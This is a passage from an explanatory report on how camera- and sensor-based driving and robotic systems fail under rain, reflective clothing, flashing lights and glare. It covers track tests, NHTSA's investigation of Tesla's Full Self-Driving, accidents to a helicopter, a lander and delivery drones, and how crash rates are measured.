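The RAV4's worst run shows why it helps to test the whole car. The car gave its warning 40 metres from the dummy and began braking at 23 metres, both about the same as in dry conditions, but still hit the dummy at 22 mph. Based on the distances and speeds, its average deceleration was about 3 m/s², and it needed about 5 m/s² to stop in time. The car would have passed a test that measured only when it first detected the obstacle. It may have stopped detecting the dummy after it started to brake, but this is unconfirmed because the published measurements do not include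 the software's detections.

Perez, in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP*, makes the same distinction for the 2026 crash-avoidance protocol of Euro NCAP, the European car-safety rating programme. A car can perform worse because of its perception or its control logic. Perez tests only perception, which helps to locate a fault but does not show whether the car would stop.

AAA's nozzle simulated only part of a rainstorm. The road was dry, no rain fell between the car and the dummy, and the radar was not sprayed. Collision rates could be higher on a wet road, where the cars would need more distance to stop. The test's collision rates are also not crash rates for ordinary driving, because most drivers would brake for a stationary car.

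The water affected steering more often than braking. The car crossed a lane marking in 11 of 16 wet runs at 45 mph (69 percent), compared with 37 percent in ideal conditions, according to Euronews. The Volkswagen Tiguan, the model with radar-only braking, left the lane in all four of its wet runs.

The team then stamped a pattern of dirt and insect remains onto the glass in front of the cameras. No car hit the dummy at either speed. The test used one pattern of spots, and a single smear across the camera's view might have a different effect.

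### Clothing that helps drivers and defeats cars

Rain and dirt are easy to identify as adversarial conditions because they also make it harder for people to see. Reflective clothing is meant to make pedestrians easier to see. Strips on the wrists, knees and ankles move in a pattern that drivers quickly recognise as a person walking.

In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2025) tested whether the strips also help automatic braking. They work at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers. At night, they drove three 2023-model vehicles at 40 km/h (25 mph) towards an adult mannequin on a crossing. They varied its clothing, the side it came from, and the lighting (none, 10 lux, or the 20 lux that federal guidance recommends).

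The team ran 167 trials. It stopped testing a condition once a car had clearly failed or succeeded twice in a row, so each car averaged a little over two trials per condition. The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84 percent of its trials and the Mazda CX-5 in 88 percent. The Subaru Forester hit it once in 53 trials.

IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) gives the average reduction in speed before the car reached the mannequin. A value of 100 percent means the car stopped in time. The table covers the low-beam results for the two cars that performed poorly.

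| Car | Road lighting | Black clothes | Black clothes with reflective strips | Reflective jacket | White clothes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V | None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Honda CR-V | 10 lux | 9% | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Honda CR-V | 20 lux | 39% | 0% | 0% | 62% |
| Mazda CX-5 | None | 30% | 0% | 53% | 38% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 10 lux | 31% | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Mazda CX-5 | 20 lux | 84% | 0% | 62% | 32% |

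Neither car slowed for black clothes with the strips, even under the recommended lighting, although the Mazda slowed for the same clothes without them. The jacket helped the Mazda in the dark but made it perform worse at 20 lux. The Honda slowed less for white clothes at 20 lux than at 10 lux. With so few trials, this difference may be chance, but it is a reason not to assume that more light always helps.

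Two of the three cars had radar as well as cameras, so at least one of the two that did not respond to the strips had radar. The Forester's results show that the strips don't defeat every system.

Kidd and Spivey do not know why the Honda and Mazda failed. They suggest that the software may have treated bright strips on black cloth as separate objects instead of parts of one person. They also suspect that the test mannequins contributed. Testing organisations use standard mannequins, and a manufacturer that tunes its software to them may produce a detector that works only for people who resemble them.

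Roadworkers usually wear strips on bright fluorescent cloth, which might keep the human outline intact. AAA's *Performance of Pedestrian Automatic Emergency Braking Systems* (2025) covers that case. Its researchers dressed a moving mannequin in a shirt and trousers that met the strictest US class for high-visibility clothing. Four cars approached it at 40 km/h, five times in each condition. At night, on low beam and without street lighting, they avoided the mannequin this often:

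| Car | Ordinary clothes | High-visibility clothes |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Accord (2024) | 2 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Toyota Camry (2025) | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Chevrolet Malibu (2025) | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Tesla Model 3 (2025) | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All four | 12 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

Overall, the cars did slightly better when the mannequin wore the safety clothing. The Accord, however, gave no warning and hit the mannequin at full speed in all five runs. In daylight, it had stopped every time for the mannequin in the same clothes.

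The Accord braked in only three of its ten night runs, all among the five with ordinary clothes. With so few runs, all three would fall in that group by chance about one time in 12 if clothing made no difference. That alone would be weak evidence, but another Honda model, the CR-V, also did not slow in any trial with the jacket or the strips. Together, the two results make chance a much less likely explanation.

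The 2025 cars were still far better than their predecessors. In AAA's 2019 tests, earlier versions of these four models hit the mannequin in all 16 night runs. Progress was uneven, though, and the Tesla's worst results came in daylight. When the mannequin wore ordinary clothes, the car warned the driver every time but never applied emergency braking. It avoided the mannequin in three runs only because the test driver lifted off the accelerator and the electric motor slowed the car. In the other two runs, it hit the mannequin at about 26 km/h.

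Hazard lists that start from human experience can miss the danger of reflective clothing. Most people would say that darkness, dark clothes and fog make a worker hard to see, and would list a safety vest as a countermeasure. In the warehouse, a manager might respond to a near miss by giving everyone reflective vests, which could make a dim aisle more dangerous with a detector like the Accord's. The HAZOP checklist is less likely to miss this hazard because it makes analysts combine "more" with an object's reflectance whether or not they expect trouble. They would still need to test whether the combination matters for their detector.

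### Flashing lights

Ambulance and police car lights are also meant to catch drivers' attention. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) studied how these lights affect cameras, after a series of crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. They used the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including that of a 2023 Tesla Model 3, to record a car with flashing roof lights, then ran four widely used detectors on the videos.

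The detectors found the car in the Tesla footage with a steady confidence above 0.9 when the lights were off. With the lights on, the confidence fluctuated and fell below 0.4 for three of the detectors that the team highlights. In one image it dropped to 0.03. The light scattered inside the lens and changed the car's colours in the image, an effect known as flare.

To check that the lights caused the swings, Feldman and colleagues pointed a light sensor at them. Its signal peaked at about 1.3 cycles per second, the same rate at which the detectors' confidence rose and fell. A car at 25 mph travels almost nine metres in one cycle. Software that waits for several good images in a row could therefore lose valuable distance each time the count restarts.

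Tracking software is supposed to bridge short gaps like these. The team added three common trackers to one of the detectors, and none made up for the lost detections.

The effect also depended on the pattern of the lights. The team tested 14 patterns, seven on a blue light and seven on a red and blue one. With the blue light, one detector still found the car in about 90 percent of images at a strict confidence threshold of 0.9. With the red and blue light, its confidence fell below 0.4 in about 20 percent of images. The effect was worse in the dark. In a separate test from five metres away, the same detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in bright daylight and 0.59 in darkness.

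These tests used real cameras but not the cars' own software. As in the NIST study, the detectors were trained on MS COCO, and a manufacturer's detector may perform better. The study shows a plausible way for a camera system to fail near an ambulance, but it doesn't establish that any of the Teslas crashed for this reason. The US road-safety regulator told the team it knew of driver-assistance systems that had not responded properly to flashing emergency lights. Tesla replied that "adversarial modifications to the environment" were outside its programme for reporting security flaws. That wording fits a flashing light set up to confuse cars, but not an ambulance crew's normal use of emergency lights at a crash scene.

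Feldman and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by training a network to remove the flare and retraining the detectors on night images with artificial flashing lights. On videos of real emergency vehicles, this raised one detector's average confidence from 0.63 to 0.81, but retraining alone had already raised it to 0.80. A second detector needed both steps to go from 0.50 to 0.71, and its share of detections with confidence above 0.8 fell from 24 to 7 percent. With a threshold of 0.8, it would therefore miss the vehicle more often than before. The team did not report false detections, which retraining can also increase.

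### From the track to a warehouse aisle

These product tests all involve cars. The nearest factory equivalent is Kurzidem and colleagues' test of their person detector in a mock-up production hall, but their miss rate measures how often the detector missed people in single images, not whether the robot arm stopped. To test the warehouse vehicle, an operator could copy the IIHS design with a mannequin dressed in the vests and overalls that the staff wear.

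Testing four outfits, three lighting levels and two directions of approach requires 24 conditions. With five ten-minute runs per condition, the test would take 20 hours. Adding three steam densities and either a clean or a dusty lens would raise that to 120 hours. A team that has to shorten such a plan will probably drop the rare combinations first.

Five successful runs don't prove much about any one condition either. A vehicle that fails 45 percent of the time would still pass five independent runs about one time in 20. Failures are more informative, because if the vehicle drives into a mannequin in a reflective vest even once, the operator knows the condition is dangerous and can look for the cause.

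Test runs don't measure how often a situation occurs in practice, such as a worker in a vest standing in a dim aisle. For roads, some of this information is available from crash records. Kidd and Spivey cite research in which automatic braking for pedestrians reduced police-reported pedestrian crashes by 27 percent overall, but which found no such reduction on unlit roads at night. Nearly three-quarters of fatal pedestrian crashes in the US happen in the dark, so the condition that was hardest in the track tests is also common. A warehouse operator would have to collect comparable figures, for example by recording for a few weeks where people walk, what they wear and which lamps are out.

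## Accident investigations

Investigators start with an injured person or a wrecked machine and work back to the conditions that preceded the accident. They know harm was possible because it has already happened, but they depend on the machine's records, which its manufacturer often controls. Both points apply to the US government's investigation of Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone. The driver must watch the road and take over when necessary.

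### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

On 17 October 2024, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, opened an investigation into about 2.4 million Tesla vehicles with Full Self-Driving (FSD). *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla with FSD engaged had entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. One crash killed a pedestrian, and another reportedly injured someone.

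On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis (EA26002), a stage that can lead to a recall. The agency's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, still with one death, and NHTSA plans to examine six more that may be related. The analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles, which is the number equipped with FSD, whether or not their owners use it.

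In 2024, the alleged defect was a failure to "react appropriately" to reduced visibility. Since the upgrade, it has been a failure to detect degraded visibility and warn the driver. Under the new wording, a car that can't see through fog does not have the defect if it recognises the problem and alerts the driver in time.

In *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024), NHTSA limits reduced visibility to circumstances "that the vehicle cannot clear", and notes that wipers can deal with general rain and headlights with darkness. The nine crashes therefore do not show how FSD performs on an ordinary wet or dark road.

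### Cameras that must judge their own view

Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021. At the same time, it developed a degradation detection system, software meant to recognise when camera visibility is too poor, and deployed it to new and existing cars.

Tesla has not published how this software works, but NHTSA's questions suggest that it is a trained classifier, with the same trade-off between false alarms and misses as a person detector. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". For both, it asks how many training images show fog, glare or dust, what the classification threshold is, and how often the software was right or wrong.

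The agency asks for details of every change since April 2023 that reduced false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and asks whether those changes made the software miss more real cases. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime.

In the crashes that investigators reviewed, Tesla's FSD failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or alerted the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers included more crashes of this kind. NHTSA found that in each of those, FSD also lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

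A late alert may be little better than none. The stopping-distance formula from the NIST simulations gives 87 metres for a car travelling at 65 mph on a dry road, with a one-second reaction time. At that speed, the car covers 87 metres in three seconds. If the alert came two seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle, the driver would have about 29 metres left for braking after reacting, and would still hit the vehicle at about 46 mph. A driver who had been looking away would probably need longer than a second to react.

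### The death on Interstate 17

The fatal crash happened near Rimrock, Arizona, just after 5 p.m. on November 27, 2023, according to the state police account carried by KQED (NHTSA gives the date as November 28). A collision between two other vehicles was already blocking one lane, and two people had got out of a Toyota 4Runner to direct traffic. A Tesla Model Y hit the Toyota and one of the two people, a 71-year-old woman, who died at the scene.

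The environmental event in this crash, which killed one person, was a low sun combined with a blocked lane on a fast road. The sensor's response is harder to establish because the regulator's documents don't describe what the camera recorded, or whether or when the driver received an alert. The relevant design decisions were to rely on cameras alone and to make the driver the backup.

Police attributed the collision to the sun in the Tesla driver's eyes, according to *NHTSA’s investigation into Tesla “full self-driving” has link to Arizona*. Electrek's *Tesla settles lawsuit over fatal ‘Full Self-Driving’ pedestrian crash* reports that glare had also impaired the drivers in the earlier accident. Glare therefore affected the camera and its human backup at the same time, much as glass affects both camera and lidar. An early warning might still have helped, since even a dazzled driver can slow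 down, but handing control to the driver would not have provided a clear view.

A hazard analysis could easily have listed low sun. The 2015 HAZOP checklist includes a light source stronger than expected, and the government's track tests in Ohio had already included driving production cars towards a low sun. The degradation detection system indicates that Tesla expected its cameras to lose visibility in some conditions. However, the public record contains no hazard analysis by Tesla, so outsiders cannot check whether its engineers had considered glare that also blinds the driver.

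### An update that might have affected three crashes

Tesla submitted its report of the fatal crash to the government on 27 June 2024, seven months after the collision. The next day, it began developing an update to the degradation detection system. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

This is a weaker claim than saying the update would have prevented three crashes, because an alert might have come earlier but still too late for the driver to avoid the crash, or the car might have hit the obstacle at a lower speed. If the analysis is right, the update also offers no obvious benefit in the other six cases. When the agency upgraded the investigation, it still did not know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it.

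In an April 2025 earnings call, Tesla also promoted a different remedy, a "direct photon-counting" capability. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the first phase, this capability supposedly eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The name suggests that the software uses the sensor's raw readings instead of a processed image, which could preserve detail that processing discards. It could not recover detail from overexposed pixels, and it would help less with fog and dust, which affect the light before it reaches the camera.

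The regulator has asked whether photon counting would have improved detection in each crash, and which cars have it.

### The questions of July 2026

Many of the 24 numbered requests in the information request of 2 July 2026 are for evidence that earlier parts of a safety assessment should have produced. Tesla must give the greatest distances at which its system can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. If it has no such measurements, it must explain how it expects performance to differ across these conditions and why.

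In another request, investigators ask how long the system takes to recognise that its view is reduced after the obscuring condition appears, how long it then takes to alert the driver, and how much time passes between the alert and disengagement. These intervals would show whether a late warning results from slow detection or from a decision to wait before alerting the driver. The investigators also ask which conditions the system cannot recognise at all.

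In one request, NHTSA asks for emails, test records and safety assessments related to "Radar Saves Us", an internal document that Tesla submitted earlier in the investigation. NHTSA considers the document particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a camera-only system. The document's contents are not public, and its title alone is not evidence that Tesla knew radar would have prevented these crashes.

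The operational design domain is also disputed. In its first request, in 2024, the agency suspected that drivers might not realise they were responsible for choosing the conditions in which to use FSD. A warehouse operator can write light and visibility limits into a vehicle's specification, but a Tesla driver has to judge them while driving, possibly with little help from the car.

The 2026 request quotes 15 examples of Tesla's publicity and asks whether they are accurate. In one, Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, replied to a post about trouble in fog, rain and direct sunlight by saying that FSD "can operate in all conditions". In another, Tesla said the system can drive in whiteout conditions.

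### Tesla's position

Tesla advertises on its website that FSD "Drives for You", and adds in a footnote that it requires active supervision and does not make the car autonomous. By that account, the driver remains responsible when visibility is poor. The company settled the lawsuit over the Arizona death on undisclosed terms, so no court will rule on the cause in that case. Transport Topics' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona* reports that Tesla said it had changed cameras on older vehicles and was still working with regulators.

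Much of Tesla's technical case is confidential. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asks NHTSA to protect its marked answers permanently, arguing that competitors could copy its technology and investigative methods and that "nefarious actors" could use the material to damage its brand. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025) does the same for a presentation on photon counting in low visibility. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) states that one later response has no public version.

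A company can have good commercial reasons for keeping details of the failures and the update secret, but this prevents outside engineers from checking whether the update works or learning from the failures. Anyone designing a camera-guided machine would benefit from knowing how dense the dust was and at what distance the software lost track of the vehicle ahead.

Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) postponed eight of them to 23 September, including those on individual crashes, photon counting and "Radar Saves Us". In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* described the investigation as still under way. By early December 2026, there was no public finding that the alleged defect exists, and the case had not led to a recall.

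### Machines damaged without injuries

Investigations of damaged equipment often get less attention, but they can be easier to interpret because the operator knows the machine well and no driver shares control. The accidents below damaged only a helicopter, a lunar lander and two delivery drones.

| Machine | Event or surroundings | Sensor's response | Design decision | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
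| NASA's Ingenuity helicopter, January 2024 | Steep, nearly featureless sand ripples on Mars | The camera recorded too few features to track | Navigation built for flat, pebbly ground | Broken rotor blades, no further flights |
| Intuitive Machines' Athena lander, March 2025 | Low sun and long shadows near the Moon's south pole | Noisy altimeter readings, and images that were hard to match with the map | Landing relied on laser altimetry and recognition of craters | Lander on its side, unable to recharge |
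| Two Amazon MK30 drones, December 2024 | Rain at a test site in Oregon | Lidar gave false altitude readings | Software stopped the motors when readings indicated a landing | Both drones fell to the ground |

Ingenuity's last flight was a short vertical hop to check its systems after the emergency landing on flight 71. It climbed to about 12 metres, hovered and came down. Investigators at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) concluded that the hard, sideways touchdown on a slope probably tipped the helicopter so quickly that the load on its blades exceeded their design limits. The blades snapped, possibly without striking the sand first. The electronics survived, and the helicopter continued to send data to the Perseverance rover.

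A HAZOP could have found this hazard by applying the guide words "no" or "less" to ground texture. JPL's account indicates that the designers knew about the limit, since they built the navigation for well-textured, flat terrain, but it does not include a hazard analysis for the later flights. Ingenuity was meant to make no more than five flights. The limit was reasonable for five flights over selected ground, but it became a greater risk as the mission continued into the dunes. The condition had already caused trouble on flights 70 and 71, though the team may still have had no better place to fly because the helicopter was already standing among the ripples.

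Intuitive Machines' lunar lander Athena touched down on 6 March 2025 about 250 metres from its target and came to rest on its side in a crater. Its solar panels could not collect enough light, and the company ended the mission the next day. When the company presented its first-quarter results that May, it gave three causes: noise and distortion in the altimeter signal, the low polar light with its long shadows, and craters that looked different from low altitude than in the orbital images used for navigation.

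These causes are different kinds of hazard. The shadows were part of the scene, and a perfect camera would have recorded them too. The craters' different appearance was a mismatch between the map and the view during descent. The altimeter problem is harder to classify, because "noise" could mean random error in the instrument or a disturbed reflection from the ground. The company's short public explanation does not specify which, or how much each cause contributed to the accident. This case therefore does not show that polar light alone would topple a lander.

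Low sun at the lunar poles follows from geometry, so any hazard analysis of the landing site could have listed it. The designers chose crater-based navigation, which shows they had thought about terrain, but their public account includes no earlier list of these three problems. The company's first lander had also tipped over, in February 2024, but the cause was an ordinary fault, a safety switch left on before launch that disabled its laser rangefinders. For its next lander, the company announced different, redundant altimeters, a velocity sensor that doesn't depend on lighting, and a larger crater database, which together address all three causes.

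Unlike Tesla's FSD, which missed vehicles, the lidar on Amazon's drones detected ground that was not there. US National Transportation Safety Board records, which Bloomberg reported in May 2025, attribute the drones' crashes to these false readings. A software update had made the lidar more susceptible to errors in rain. Each drone's motors stopped while it was still high above the test site, but nobody was hurt.

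Amazon had presented the MK30 as able to fly in light rain, so rain was within the drone's intended conditions. Amazon had therefore considered rain, but the record does not show that it had traced how rain could cause a false altitude reading and then a motor shutdown. A hazard analysis should have examined that sequence again after the software changed. Applying the guide word "other than" to the measured altitude would lead an analyst to ask what happens if the drone measures zero in mid-air.

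Bloomberg reported that an earlier model had switches that independently confirmed contact with the ground, and that Amazon had left them out of the MK30. People familiar with the programme thought the switches would probably have prevented the crashes. Amazon called that conclusion misleading. It changed the drone's software before resuming deliveries in spring 2025, after a pause of about two months. The company said the main reason for the pause was the risk that dust in Arizona could disturb the altitude readings, rather than the crashes. Dust and rain may therefore have threatened the same measurement, although only rain is known to have brought drones down.

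### Crashes missing from the count

A single accident can show how a condition leads to harm, but comparing conditions requires a reliable count of accidents. The count in the Tesla investigation is uncertain. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period.

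Late reports cause another gap. A 2021 federal order requires US manufacturers to report certain crashes involving driver assistance. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) found that Tesla had filed numerous reports several months or more after the crashes, although most of the reports were due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Any crash count made in the meantime would have been too low.

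Senator Markey's office warned in a June 2026 letter that Tesla's own safety data may undercount some of the most serious incidents, because the company collects much of its information over the mobile network and a severe impact can destroy the equipment that sends it. The undercount would also vary with conditions, since a crash in fog on a remote road with poor reception is less likely to reach the database than one in a sunny city.

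The definition of a relevant crash can change the total. In 2024, the agency asked for crashes in which FSD had been engaged at any time in the 30 seconds before impact. In 2026, it shortened the window to 15 seconds. If a driver took over in thick fog and crashed 20 seconds later, the crash would count under the first definition but not the second.

Some reports may turn out not to belong in the count. On 13 October 2026, a Tesla drove through a motorway closure in Fairfield, California, marked by cones, flares and emergency lights, and seriously injured two officers in a parked patrol car. The driver reportedly said he had been asleep with FSD engaged. According to Digital Trends, investigators had not independently confirmed his account, and nobody had established whether a visual limitation contributed to the crash. The flashing lights fit the effect Feldman and colleagues measured in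 cameras, but without the car's logs this is only a possible explanation.

Public records rarely show whether conditions such as fog or glare caused a perception failure. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified further deaths in federal filings, but redactions limit what readers can learn from them. A fatal crash with driver assistance engaged does not necessarily involve a perception failure.

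### Crashes per mile in each condition

Even if every crash were in the database with the weather recorded correctly, the totals would not show which conditions are more dangerous, because cars drive far more miles in some conditions than in others. Some invented figures for one fleet illustrate this.

| Condition | Miles driven | Crashes | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 9,000,000 | 18 | 2 |
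| Darkness | 950,000 | 5 | 5.3 |
| Fog | 50,000 | 1 | 20 |

Clear daylight has the most crashes but the lowest crash rate. Fog has the highest rate, but it is based on a single crash. Its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.5 to 111 crashes per million miles, so fog could be less dangerous than daylight or far more dangerous than the table suggests. Fleets need to drive a large number of miles in fog before the two rates can be compared reliably.

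The regulator does not have the figures for such a table. It has asked Tesla for monthly mileage by vehicle model and driving mode, such as FSD or manual driving, but not by light or weather. Complete answers would give the crash rate per FSD mile, but not per FSD mile in fog. Dividing the nine crashes by 3.2 million vehicles would be worse, because that total includes cars whose owners never switch the system on. Saffary and colleagues' California crash reports also lack mileage by light and weather.

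Even with mileage data, crash rates in fog would be hard to interpret. Fog is common at dawn and on certain roads, so a higher rate could come from the hour or the road rather than from the cameras. Drivers also slow down in fog, and cautious ones may switch FSD off. A lower rate could therefore mean only that people had stopped using the system when it was most likely to fail.

A control group helps with these problems. Jessica Cicchino of IIHS used one in *Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (2022), the source of the 27 percent reduction mentioned with the track tests. She compared cars with and without automatic braking for pedestrians, using models on which it was optional. The cars were otherwise alike and presumably travelled on similar roads in similar weather. The sample included nearly 1,500 police-reported pedestrian crashes.

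One of her methods compared crashes per insured vehicle year. The other needed no mileage data because it estimated exposure from a type of crash that the braking system cannot influence. A group of cars that is driven a lot after dark should also have more of these crashes after dark.

Suppose that in daylight, cars without the system hit 50 pedestrians for every 100 unrelated crashes, and cars with it hit 34. The ratio is 34/50 = 0.68, a 32 percent reduction. If both groups hit 60 per 100 on unlit roads, the ratio there is 1 and the system has made no measurable difference, although pedestrians face greater danger in the dark.

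Those counts are invented, but they follow the pattern in Cicchino's study. Automatic braking reduced the odds of hitting a pedestrian by 32 percent in daylight and 33 percent on lit roads at night. Cicchino found no difference between the two groups on unlit roads, and no evidence of a benefit where the speed limit was 50 mph or more or when the car was turning.

Comparing cars with and without the safety feature gives much better evidence about darkness than a list of night-time crashes, because both groups were driven in the dark. The result also agrees with the IIHS track tests, in which two of the three cars did poorly. But drivers who pay extra for a safety feature may be more careful, which could exaggerate its benefit. The cars were from model years 2017 to 2020, so newer systems may do better in the dark.

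The comparison measures how much the braking system helps under each kind of light, not how dangerous that light is. To make the same comparison for FSD in fog, researchers would need to know when drivers had FSD switched on, what the visibility was, and how comparable cars without FSD fared on the same roads. Tesla could supply part of this data from its driving logs, and weather stations some of the rest.
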